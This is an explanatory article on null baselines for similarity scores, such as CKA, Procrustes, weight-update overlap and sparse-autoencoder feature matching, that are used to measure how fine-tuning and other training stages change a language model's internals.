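# Null baselines for measuring how much a neural network's internals change between training stages

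## What similarity scores measure and why they need a baseline

Developers train a modern language model in stages. The first and by far the longest, pretraining, trains the network to predict text. Later stages train it to follow instructions, answer in a certain style or solve math problems. To learn how a later stage changed the network's internals, researchers usually compare the network before and after that stage and summarize the comparison as a number.

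*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) compares BERT, an early language model from Google, before and after further training on an inference task (given two sentences, decide whether the first implies the second). After this training, the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 to the pretrained model, out of a maximum of 1.

They called 0.84 very high, and it is high compared with 1. But 1 is the score of a model with no further training, which makes it an odd baseline for a fine-tuned model. Any training changes the network somewhat, and a few thousand updates on more Wikipedia text would presumably have lowered the score too. Without measuring that drop, we can't tell how much of the fine-tuned model's drop came from the inference task. If the Wikipedia updates had also given 0.84, the scores would show no effect specific to the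 task in this layer. If they had given 0.99, most of the drop would be due to the task, or at least to something in the fine-tuning that Wikipedia text lacks.

A network is a stack of layers, each of which transforms its input using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The weights change during training and are fixed afterwards. A layer's activations are the vectors it computes from a particular input, one for each token (a word or a piece of one). In the standard version of BERT, each vector has 768 entries. A training stage is a phase of training with its own data and objective. Besides pretraining, the usual stages are supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards given to its own answers. The base model is the model before the stage under study, so in a study of reinforcement learning, it may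 already have gone through supervised fine-tuning.

Training also depends on chance, because some weights start from random values and the examples arrive in random order. A single number, the seed, determines both. Sibling runs are two runs of the same stage that start from the same base model and differ only in seed.

### Scores on activations

To compare a layer in two models, researchers feed both models the same $n$ tokens and stack the layer's activation vectors into two matrices, $X$ for the first model and $Y$ for the second, with a row per token and a column per neuron. Subtracting the matrices entry by entry is usually a poor way to compare them, because neurons have no natural order, and rotating the activation space at one layer and undoing the rotation at the next doesn't change what the network computes. Researchers therefore design scores that keep the same value under certain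 transformations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) note in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that a score cannot detect any transformation it disregards.

One might want to disregard every invertible linear map, since a following linear layer could reverse any of them. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proved that this goes too far. If a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs, and the activations have full rank, such a score comes out the same whichever networks one compares. They proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which stays the same under a narrower set of changes. In its linear form, after subtracting each column's mean, it is

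$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The formula is easier to read in another form. The matrix $XX^{\top}$ holds the dot product of every token's vector with every other token's, which makes it a map of which tokens lie near which in the first model. $YY^{\top}$ is the same map for the second. CKA is the cosine between the two maps, once one has flattened each into a long list. It runs from 0 to 1. Rotating, reflecting or reordering the neurons leaves it unchanged; so does multiplying all activations by one constant, and, because of the centring, so does adding the same vector to every token's activation. Stretching some directions more than others does change it.

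Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which came to machine learning from neuroscience, rests on the same idea and leaves more to the user. One picks an inner measure $s$, computes it for every pair of tokens within each model, and then correlates the two resulting lists:

$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(v(S^X),\,v(S^Y)\big),\qquad S^X_{ij}=s(x_i,x_j).$$

Here $x_i$ is the activation of token $i$ and $v$ lists the entries above the diagonal. Merchant and colleagues computed the 0.84 for BERT this way from 5,000 tokens (about 12.5 million pairs), using cosine similarity as the inner measure and Pearson correlation as the outer one.

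These choices determine which changes RSA ignores. With cosines inside, the score stays the same under rotation and rescaling, but adding a constant vector to every activation changes the angles and hence the score, whereas linear CKA would stay the same. With Pearson correlation inside, the version neuroscientists first used, even a rotation can change the score. Because of the outer correlation, the RSA score would also stay at exactly 1 if fine-tuning raised every pairwise cosine by 0.1, making all tokens slightly more alike.

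The third score is a distance, so that 0 means "the same". Orthogonal Procrustes looks for the rotation or reflection $Q$ that brings one set of activations as close as possible to the other, and measures what remains:

$$d_{\mathrm{Proc}}(X,Y)=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\lVert XQ-Y\rVert_F^2=\lVert X\rVert_F^2+\lVert Y\rVert_F^2-2\lVert X^{\top}Y\rVert_*.$$

The last term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of $X^{\top}Y$. Some papers take the square root of the whole expression, which matters when comparing numbers across papers. Rotation does not change the distance, but scaling and shifts do, so researchers usually centre the activations and divide them by their Frobenius norm first. The squared distance then lies between 0 and 2.

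CKA and Procrustes both use the matrix $X^{\top}Y$, but CKA sums the squares of its singular values, while Procrustes sums the singular values themselves. This difference matters, for example, in a layer where one direction carries half the variance and a hundred others share the remaining half equally. Deleting those hundred directions removes half the variance, yet linear CKA between the layer before and after the deletion is 0.995, close to its maximum of 1. The normalised Procrustes distance is 0.59.

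Real networks show the same pattern. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, lowest-variance first, until the layer differed from the original by more than two BERTs with different seeds usually differ from each other. This took about 85% of the components when they measured distance with Procrustes and 97% with CKA. With 97% deleted, the accuracy of a simple classifier predicting sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Two training stages can therefore have a CKA of 0.99 and still differ considerably in their low-variance directions.

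### Scores on weight updates

Activations depend on the inputs one happens to choose. Some researchers avoid this by comparing the weights. Write $\theta_0$ for all the weights of the base model and $\theta_k$ for those after training run $k$; the update is $\Delta\theta_k=\theta_k-\theta_0$, and the similarity of two updates is their cosine,

$$\cos(\Delta\theta_i,\Delta\theta_j)=\frac{\langle\Delta\theta_i,\Delta\theta_j\rangle}{\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\theta_j\rVert}.$$

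This score compares two runs, whereas the activation scores above can also compare a model with an earlier version of itself. It measures only whether the runs moved in the same direction, not how far each moved. It doesn't account for reordered or rotated neurons, but that matters little for runs that share a base model, because each weight in one run starts out as the same weight in the other.

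A shared starting point can make the cosine between two updates misleading, though, so interpreting it requires knowing where each training run began. *ACLArena* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.98 between the updates for two tasks, e-commerce and instruction following. But it trained the tasks in sequence and measured the second update from the original base model, so that update contained all of the first plus a small addition. When it isolated what each task had added, every cosine among its four tasks was within 0.004 of zero. *GRRR* (2026) found a related effect when comparing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The updates were nearly orthogonal when the second stage followed the first, and substantially more aligned when both started separately from the same base.

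A cruder score asks which weights moved at all. If $I_1$ and $I_2$ are the sets of weights that two runs changed, the one-sided overlap is

$$o_1=\frac{|I_1\cap I_2|}{|I_1|},$$

the share of the first set that the second one covers. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, use it, counting a weight as changed if it moved by more than 0.00001. In one experiment they trained an 8-billion-parameter model twice with different seeds, and the overlap was 60.5%. Each run had changed 36.7% of the weights, so a random selection of the same size would have covered 36.7% of the other run's set anyway. That second figure turns the first into evidence.

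### Sparse dictionaries

All of these scores summarise a whole layer, or a whole network, and leave open what it was that changed. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to break activations into parts that a person can look at one by one. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation vector $h$ and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

$$z=\sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

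The encoder computes how strongly each dictionary entry is active, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these strengths to zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the corresponding directions, which are the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training minimises the error $\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$, with either a penalty on the strengths or a hard limit on how many entries may be active at once. For example, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trains dictionaries of 16,384 entries on GPT-2 and allows 64 to be active per token. A feature is one dictionary direction together with the inputs on which it is active. These inputs may have something recognisable in common, such as percentages or adverbs of frequency.

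A training stage can seem to change a network much more when one compares SAE features instead of raw activations. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares the same activations before and after fine-tuning both ways. The raw vectors keep a cosine similarity above 0.96 throughout, but after encoding with a pretrained SAE, the cosine similarity of their codes $z$ falls as low as 0.557. The encoder's cut-off probably explains part of this drop, since a small change in the activations can push a weakly active feature to zero or turn on an inactive one. These scores alone don't establish whether the raw comparison understates a massive change or the SAE comparison overstates a trivial one. To tell, one would have to measure how far the codes move under an equally small perturbation unrelated to the fine-tuning.

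Researchers can also train one SAE on each of two models and ask how many features the dictionaries have in common. The entries come in arbitrary order, so this requires matching. The cheap way is best match: for each feature in dictionary $A$, with decoder direction $e_i^A$, find the feature in $B$ whose direction has the highest cosine with it. The match rate is then the share of features whose best match clears a threshold, usually 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees:

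$$\text{match rate}=\frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F}\mathbf 1\Big\{\max_j\cos(e_i^A,e_j^B)\ge 0.7\Big\},$$

with $F$ the number of features in $A$. Under this rule several features of $A$ may claim the same partner, and the rate from $A$ to $B$ can differ from the rate from $B$ to $A$. The alternative is one-to-one assignment. An optimisation procedure known as the Hungarian algorithm pairs off the two dictionaries so that the average cosine is as high as possible, and then applies the threshold to the pairs.

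In practice the choice between the two matters little; Gerasimov and colleagues obtained sets of matched features that overlapped by 98%. The criterion for a match may matter more. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a feature as shared only if it has the same partner when matched by encoder and by decoder, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each case. By this count, two SAEs for the same layer of Llama 3 8B that differed only in seed shared about 30% of their features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside the looser best-match rate and the average of the best cosines. A "percentage of shared features" may mean either the strict count or the best-match rate, so readers have to check which.

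A crosscoder makes the matching step unnecessary. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced it as a single dictionary for several layers or several models at once. In the two-model case the encoder reads the activations of both models for the same token and produces one common code $f$; two separate decoders then rebuild each model's activation from that code:

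$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\mathrm{base}}a^{\mathrm{base}}+W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\mathrm{ft}}a^{\mathrm{ft}}+b\big),\qquad \hat a^{m}=W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{m}f+b^{m},$$

with $m$ standing for the base or the fine-tuned model, and ReLU for the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Every feature thus has one activation strength but two decoder directions, $d_i^{\mathrm{base}}$ and $d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}$. If only the fine-tuned model makes use of a feature, the base decoder has no need of it, and its direction should shrink towards length zero. The relative decoder norm expresses this as a share:

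$$r_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{base}}\rVert+\lVert d_i^{\mathrm{ft}}\rVert}.$$

A value of 0.5 means that both models share the feature equally, 1 means that only the fine-tuned model has it, and 0 means that only the base model has it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) puts the base model's length in the numerator instead, which only reverses the scale.

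*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different formula. It divides the difference between the two lengths by the larger one, then rescales the result to run from 0 to 1. The two formulas agree only at 0, 0.5 and 1, so a cut-off for one has to be converted before it is used with the other. For example, Minder and colleagues call a feature exclusive to the fine-tuned model if it scores above 0.9, which is equivalent to 0.83 as a share of length.

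Lindsey and colleagues applied a crosscoder with a million features to Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found between four and five thousand features specific to each, or under half a percent per model. Like the 0.84, this result is hard to interpret without a baseline. Fine-tuning may have created those features, or a crosscoder of this size may produce a few thousand features specific to one model whenever two models differ slightly.

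### Null baselines

A null baseline is the score, or the spread of scores, when the change of interest is absent and everything else, including the layer, the inputs and the formula, is kept as equal as possible. Merchant and colleagues found that their fine-tuned model was much less similar to the original on sentences from the inference task than on Wikipedia sentences, so a baseline computed on one kind of text is not a reliable reference for a score computed on the other. Often the baseline requires an additional training run, called a control arm, that matches the real one but leaves out the ingredient under study.

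The right null baseline depends on the claim being tested. Mukherjee and colleagues measured an overlap of 60.5% between the weights changed under two different seeds. This is well above the 36.7% expected from a random selection, which supports the claim that two seeds tend to alter the same weights. If two different training algorithms changed equally many weights and had an overlap of 50%, that would still be far above chance. But the baseline for claiming that the algorithms differ would be 60.5%, since changing the seed alone lowers the overlap from 100% to 60.5%.

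A similarity score has to be above chance to show that two models correspond, which is seldom in doubt for a fine-tuned model and its own base. The other baselines test whether a training stage changed something, and for that the observed similarity has to fall *below* the baseline. BERT's 0.84 could be well above chance without being below any of the other baselines.

Variation between seeds is the most familiar of these. Ding and colleagues counted a difference as detectable only if it exceeded the distance between networks with different random initialisations. This baseline is easily confused with an error bar. The 0.84 for BERT is an average over three models, each pretrained from scratch and then fine-tuned, with a margin of 0.02. The margin describes how closely the score repeats, but not how similar two runs with different seeds are to each other. Even a highly repeatable 0.84 could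 be what any other training would have produced.

Testing that last possibility requires a control arm. One can continue pretraining the base model on as much text as the fine-tuning used and measure how far the activations move. If they move as far as they did under fine-tuning, the drop to 0.84 reflects further training in general. If they move less, the difference may still not come from what the model is supposed to learn from the labels, because fine-tuning also introduces a new data format and a new objective. A second control arm keeps the format and objective but removes the content by assigning labels at random or, in reinforcement learning, by giving rewards regardless of the answer.

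Scores based on SAEs also need a comparison between two SAEs trained on the same model. If those two share only 30% of their features, then a 30% match rate between the SAEs of a base model and a fine-tuned one is no evidence that fine-tuning changed the model.

| Question | Null baseline |
|---|---|
| Is there any correspondence at all? | Chance agreement: the same score with the inputs shuffled, or with weights or directions picked at random |
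| Would another seed differ as much? | Sibling runs of the same stage from the same base model |
| Would any further training do this? | Continued pretraining on the same amount of text |
| Does the content of the training signal matter? | The same stage with random labels or random rewards |
| Would a second dictionary on the same model differ as much? | A dictionary retrained on the same activations with a new seed |

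## Agreement expected by chance

Linear CKA often gives two unrelated sets of activations a similarity score well above 0. For example, two matrices of independent random numbers, each with 1,000 rows for tokens and 4,096 columns for neurons (the width of Llama 3 8B), have a CKA of about 0.80. Anyone who saw that score in a paper would probably take it for strong agreement.

### Why unrelated activations score above zero

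The map of dot products between tokens shows why. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ tokens and $p$ neurons, and every entry is an independent draw from a standard Gaussian. Each diagonal entry of $XX^{\top}$ is a token's dot product with itself, a sum of $p$ squares that comes to about $p$. The other entries are dot products between different tokens. Their $p$ terms are as often negative as positive, so these entries average 0 and have a typical size of $\sqrt{p}$. The map $YY^{\top}$ has the same pattern, with different noise off the diagonal.

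CKA is the cosine between these two maps. When one multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products, the off-diagonal noise mostly cancels. The diagonals agree, however, because every token resembles itself in both models, and their $n$ entries contribute about $np^2$. The squared length of each map is about $np^2$ from the diagonal plus $n^2p$ from everything else. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]\approx\frac{np^2}{np^2+n^2p}=\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

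This shortcut skips the centring, but the full calculation gives the same result. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić prove a formula that gives $(n-1)p^2$ as the expected value of $\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$ for centred, independent activations. For Gaussian entries, the expected value of $\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F^2$ is $(n-1)p(n+p)$. Dividing the first by the second gives $p/(n+p)$.

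The formula gives 0.80 for $p=4096$ and $n=1000$, and 0.04 if $n$ rises to 100,000. Merchant and colleagues used only 5,000 tokens to measure their score of 0.84 for BERT, but chance agreement doesn't inflate it much because their RSA score leaves out the diagonal, which puts its chance level close to 0. Linear CKA with 768 neurons and 5,000 tokens would have a chance level of 0.13. An "unbiased" variant of CKA also removes the diagonal and makes some further corrections.

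Too few tokens also make related models look more alike than they are. Gröger and colleagues prove an extreme case. If two Gaussian representations share part of their signal and one keeps widening them while the number of tokens stays fixed, their CKA approaches 1, however small the shared part. The argument about diagonals gives the cases in between. If the CKA would be $s$ with unlimited tokens, then with $n$ tokens it is about

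$$c+(1-c)\,s,\qquad c=\frac{p}{n+p}.$$

Two models with a true CKA of 0.50 would therefore score 0.90 on 1,000 tokens and 0.52 on 100,000. A researcher who used 1,000 tokens could easily conclude that a training stage had barely changed a layer. The same error could make larger models appear to change less under fine-tuning, since they usually have wider layers.

Real activations differ from this example in one important way: a few directions often carry much of the variance. The formula then needs an effective number of dimensions in place of $p$, namely

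$$p_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal component. If all the variances are equal, this is just $p$. In a layer where one direction carries half the variance and a hundred others share the rest equally, it is about 4, and the chance level with 1,000 tokens falls to 0.004. The width of a layer alone thus tells us little about its chance level. It is safer to measure chance on the activations themselves.

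### The permutation null

Gröger and colleagues do this by breaking the link between the two models' inputs. Their procedure works with any similarity score.

1. Compute the score $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$ with the tokens correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the rows of $Y$, so that token 1 in the first model now sits opposite, say, token 738 in the second, and compute the score again. Repeat this $K$ times with a new shuffle each time.
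3. Sort the $K$ shuffled scores together with $s_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and take the one at position $\lceil(1-\alpha)(K+1)\rceil$ as the critical value $\tau$. With $K=200$ and $\alpha=0.05$, this is the 191st of 201.
4. Rescale the observed score:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\mathrm{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

Shuffling leaves each model's own activations as they were. The width, the number of tokens and the dominant directions all stay the same, and only the correspondence between the models disappears. If there had been no correspondence to begin with, the correct pairing would be just another shuffle. The observed score would then be equally likely to land at any position in the sorted list, so it would exceed $\tau$ at most 5% of the time. The same list gives a p-value,

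$$p_{\mathrm{val}}=\frac{1+\#\{k:\,s^{(k)}\ge s_{\mathrm{obs}}\}}{K+1},$$

with $s^{(k)}$ for the score after the $k$-th shuffle. With 200 shuffles it cannot go below 1/201, or about 0.005.

The rescaling sets chance to 0 and keeps identical activations at 1. In the Gaussian example, where $\tau$ is about 0.80, a raw CKA of 0.90 becomes 0.5, the value that unlimited tokens would have given, because the rescaling reverses the formula $c+(1-c)s$ with $\tau$ in place of $c$. It corrects slightly too much, since $\tau$ lies near the top of the chance scores, above their average.

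The guarantee requires that the tokens be interchangeable, but tokens from the same document aren't, because they share a topic and a context. Their activations therefore tend to cluster in both models. Shuffling individual tokens breaks up these clusters and makes the chance level too low. Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for grouped data. For text, one could swap whole passages of equal length, keeping the token order within each.

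The procedure needs a further correction when a study searches for the best match among many layers. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs made up of one layer from each model. Even if the models are unrelated, the highest of 1,024 scores will be well above the average. Gröger and colleagues derive an upper bound for this highest score that grows with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of pairs.

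The solution is to repeat the search for the highest score in every shuffle of the null. For each shuffle, one applies the same reordering to every layer of the second model, computes all 1,024 scores and keeps only the highest. The resulting 200 maxima, one per shuffle, replace the 200 single scores in steps 3 and 4. The reordering is the same for every layer because neighbouring layers resemble each other, so their chance scores rise and fall together. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum does not work, since scores calibrated that way still rose with depth in simulations with 2 to 128 layers of pure noise.

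A study that compares layer 10 before and after fine-tuning involves no search and can skip this step. Studies of training stages more often pick out the layer that changed most, which also means selecting from many noisy scores. Shuffling inputs cannot correct for this selection, because the relevant noise comes from training.

These corrections can weaken a published trend. According to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, increasingly capable networks converge on a shared representation of the world, even when some process images and others text. Gröger and colleagues retested this on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Calibration reduced the correlation between the best CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. The ratio of width to sample size in these comparisons ranged from 0.19 to 8. Over that range, chance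 alone would have raised CKA from 0.16 to 0.89 if the activations had varied equally in all directions.

A score based on neighbours was affected much less, and its correlation with capability stayed near 0.85. It counts how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours are the same in both models. Its chance level is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours, here about 0.01, whatever the width. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only in their local neighbourhoods. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. It applies the same calibration to a global measure, the overlap between the two models' minimum spanning trees (the shortest sets of links that connect all inputs), and finds that this overlap also rises with capability. It argues that networks group inputs in similar ways but match much less on the exact distances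 between them. Both groups of researchers accept the shuffling null.

### Overlap between changed weights

For sets of changed weights, simple counting gives the chance level. Suppose one run changes a fraction $q_1$ of $N$ weights and another changes a fraction $q_2$, independently of each other. They should then have $q_1q_2N$ changed weights in common. Dividing by the size of the first set, $q_1N$, gives

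$$\mathbb{E}[o_1]=q_2.$$

The one-sided overlap expected by chance is therefore the density of the *other* set, which is 36.7% for the two seeds Mukherjee and colleagues compared. They also compared two runs on different training data, and two runs that differed in seed, data and algorithm. The table gives the share of the smaller set that the larger one covers, and the last column rescales this share so that chance is 0 and full coverage is 1.

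| What differed between the runs | Chance | Observed | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 36.7% | 60.5% | 0.38 |
| Training data | 36.7% | 67.1% | 0.48 |
| Seed, data and algorithm | 23.0% | 59.1% | 0.47 |

The raw overlap percentage depends heavily on which set it is measured against. For the two datasets, the larger set of weights covers 67.1% of the smaller one, but the smaller covers only 26.7% of the larger. Both percentages are based on the same shared weights, and both are 1.8 times the level expected by chance (36.7% and 14.6%, respectively).

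The order of the rescaled values is odd, because changing the seed, the data and the algorithm together is unlikely to leave two runs more alike than changing the seed alone. The third comparison uses a different base model, which may explain part of this. The baseline may also be too simple, because it assumes that every weight is equally easy to change.

The models store their weights in bfloat16, a number format with two to three significant digits. Neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02, but about 0.000008 apart near 0.001. A small update can therefore be lost to rounding when the weight is large and survive when it is small. Any two runs from the same base model would then tend to show changes in the same small weights, even if their updates had nothing else in common. A stricter baseline would draw random sets whose weights match those in the real sets in size. It is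 not known how much of the gap between 36.7% and 60.5% would remain.

Chance is an even weaker standard for the cosine between two whole updates. For random directions in a space of 8 billion weights, this cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.000011. A cosine of 0.001 would be about ninety times larger, but the updates would still be almost orthogonal.

Low overlaps also need to be compared with the overlap expected by chance. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a randomly chosen 1% of a model's weights, using reinforcement learning on tasks such as school mathematics. They tried 20 different random selections, on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They count all 20 as successes, and nearly all matched or beat training the full set of weights.

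They also report that the successful selections hardly overlap, with a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005. This is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. For two independent selections of density $q$, its expected value is

$$J=\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2}=\frac{q}{2-q},$$

which for $q=0.01$ is 0.00503. For the larger model they measured 0.005031. The match is no surprise, since they drew the selections before training began and no weight outside them could change. Adewuyi and colleagues give the chance value themselves, but they also treat the low overlap as evidence against a single privileged subnetwork. The evidence is really that random selections train well. The overlap was fixed in advance and would have been 0.005 even if all 20 runs had failed.

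The figures of 60.5% and 0.005 differ partly because they use different formulas. As a Jaccard similarity, the overlap between the two seeds of Mukherjee and colleagues is 0.43, against a chance value of 0.22. The rest of the gap comes from the experiments. Mukherjee and colleagues let training change any weight, and two runs tended to change the same ones. In the other experiment, the researchers chose which weights to train, and training worked with whichever ones they chose, at a learning rate a hundred times higher than for the full model. Reinforcement learning may well favour certain weights even though it can also work by changing others.

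### Randomised networks and random dictionaries

Shuffling the inputs removes every relation between two models, including those that don't come from training. Even an untrained network gives similar activations to similar inputs, because those inputs share words. A stricter null therefore keeps the inputs paired and replaces the network's weights with random numbers. This shows how much of a result comes from the text and the architecture.

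For SAEs, a great deal of agreement is expected by chance. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of these models with random weights of the same mean and variance. To score each feature, they had a language model describe it from the texts on which it is most active, then judge from that description alone whether marked tokens in other texts activate the feature.

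Features from the trained and random networks scored about the same in the largest model, while the trained network had a clearer lead in the smallest. The test can still produce low scores, however. When Heap and colleagues gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector, so that no word had a stable representation, the scores fell almost to chance.

The structure that makes features in random networks interpretable may come from language itself. Any given word or topic is rare, so the input is already sparse, and multiplying it by a random matrix preserves that sparsity. Features in random networks tend to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained networks respond to more tokens in later layers. The interpretability score doesn't capture this difference. High interpretability scores in a fine-tuned model therefore don't show that fine-tuning, or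 even pretraining, created the features.

Another baseline keeps the network unchanged and randomises the dictionary. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, mainly for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They fixed the decoder directions at random values in one version and the encoder in another. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. The soft-frozen dictionaries scored close to ordinary ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing specific facts in the model's output.

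The soft-frozen SAE can still learn a lot, so its results don't show that random directions do as well as learned ones. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with a direction learned without that constraint. The fully random versions did clearly worse on most measures. They explained about 0.6 of the variance, compared with 0.85 for an ordinary SAE and 0.79 for the soft-frozen one, and with a random encoder only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7. In a test of how well a single feature identifies a concept, such as a person's profession, a fully random decoder did about as well as the ordinary SAE, matching its score of 0.70 at one setting. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, some will fit almost any concept by chance.

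Chance predicts a match rate of practically zero between two dictionaries. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others has a cosine of about 0.15, far below the usual threshold of 0.7. The 30% match rate that Paulo and Belrose found for two seeds is therefore far above chance. This baseline holds only if the dictionaries start from different random directions. Korznikov and colleagues observed that decoder directions stay near their starting points during training, so two dictionaries with the same starting points could match without having learned the same features.

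*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general hypothesis test that uses randomised networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" brain activity, because they had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. To apply the test, researchers run the full analysis on the real network and on $B$ randomised copies, then count how many copies do at least as well as the real one. The p-value is one plus this count, divided by $B+1$, as in the shuffling procedure. With twenty copies, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.048.

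The paper tests this on BERT with a simple classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether a film review is positive. Every layer of the pretrained model beat guessing by a wide margin, but none did significantly better than 100 randomised copies. When the classifier predicted parts of speech instead, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. In Pythia-160m, the coordinates of places can be predicted from the activations for their names. Here too, much of the information is present before the network does any processing, since the input embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduce this to 38%, while the trained layers raise it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between trained and random is far too large to be chance.

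The randomisation has to suit the score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists a random rotation of the activations among the nulls that need less compute, but a rotation would leave CKA unchanged, so it would be useless as a null for that score. The paper also lists a partially trained checkpoint. In a study of fine-tuning, the base model can serve as this checkpoint. If a classifier does equally well on the base model, fine-tuning did not add the information the classifier uses.

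### Why chance cannot measure the size of a change

A fine-tuned model's similarity to its own base is nearly always above chance, however much the model has changed. Suppose that, on 100,000 tokens, two layers of 4,096 neurons each have CKAs of 0.99 and 0.70 with the same layers in the base model. The chance level is at most about 0.04, so both would score above all 200 shuffles and get the same p-value of 0.005. Calibration would barely change the scores, leaving the first at 0.99 and lowering the second to 0.69.

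Calibration is still worthwhile, especially when there are few tokens or the models differ in width. It sets the bottom of the scale at chance agreement but doesn't show whether 0.70 is a large change. Judging that requires other baselines, such as sibling runs or, for crosscoders, a test on two identical models.

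## Variation between runs with different random seeds

A "seed baseline" can come from two different experiments. Some researchers pretrain a model from scratch several times with different seeds and measure how much the results differ. Others repeat only the later stage from the same base model, which gives sibling runs. Sibling runs usually end up much closer together because only the later stage can make them differ, whereas models pretrained from different seeds start with unrelated random weights.

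The choice also limits which scores one can use. A comparison between pretraining seeds needs one that ignores rotation, such as CKA or Procrustes. With sibling runs, whose neurons still correspond, one can also subtract weights or activations directly. (Sparse dictionaries have seeds of their own, which add variation even if the network stays the same.)

### Models pretrained from different seeds

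Ding and colleagues count a difference as detectable only if it exceeds the distance between models trained with different seeds. They measured that distance on BERT models with different pretraining seeds. For five pairs of these models, they compared each layer of one with every layer of both models.

The measured difference between seeds depends heavily on the score. Ding and colleagues tried CKA, Procrustes and projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA). PWCCA finds pairs of directions, one in each layer, along which the activations correlate most strongly, then averages these correlations, giving more weight to directions that account for more of the activations. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT was further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. By CKA, the two seventh layers were closer to each other than layer 7 was to layers 4 or 10 of the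 same network. By Procrustes, two layers of the same network had to be four or five layers apart before the distance between them exceeded the distance between seeds.

Each score has a different threshold. PWCCA reached its threshold after the researchers deleted about 55% of the principal components of BERT's last layer, compared with 85% for Procrustes and 97% for CKA. The sentiment classifier's accuracy fell from 80% to 75% with 55% of the components deleted, and to 70% with 85% deleted. PWCCA could therefore detect damage to a layer that CKA would miss.

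This baseline is lenient for fine-tuning, so large changes can look unremarkable. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, and a short stage of training rarely moves it as far from them as retraining from a new seed would. If fine-tuning did as much damage to BERT's last layer as deleting 90% of its components, the change measured by CKA would still be smaller than the difference between two pretraining seeds.

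*Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* gives an extreme example of how little tuning can change a network. Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) studied small image classifiers trained to learn new categories from a handful of labelled pictures. They compared each layer before and after the classifiers adapted to new categories, using a similarity score based on canonical correlations. All the layers except the final one scored above 0.9, while the final layer, which has to learn the new categories, scored below 0.5. The small changes in the earlier layers had little effect on accuracy, which with five pictures per category was 63.1% when every layer could adapt and 61.0% when only the final one could.

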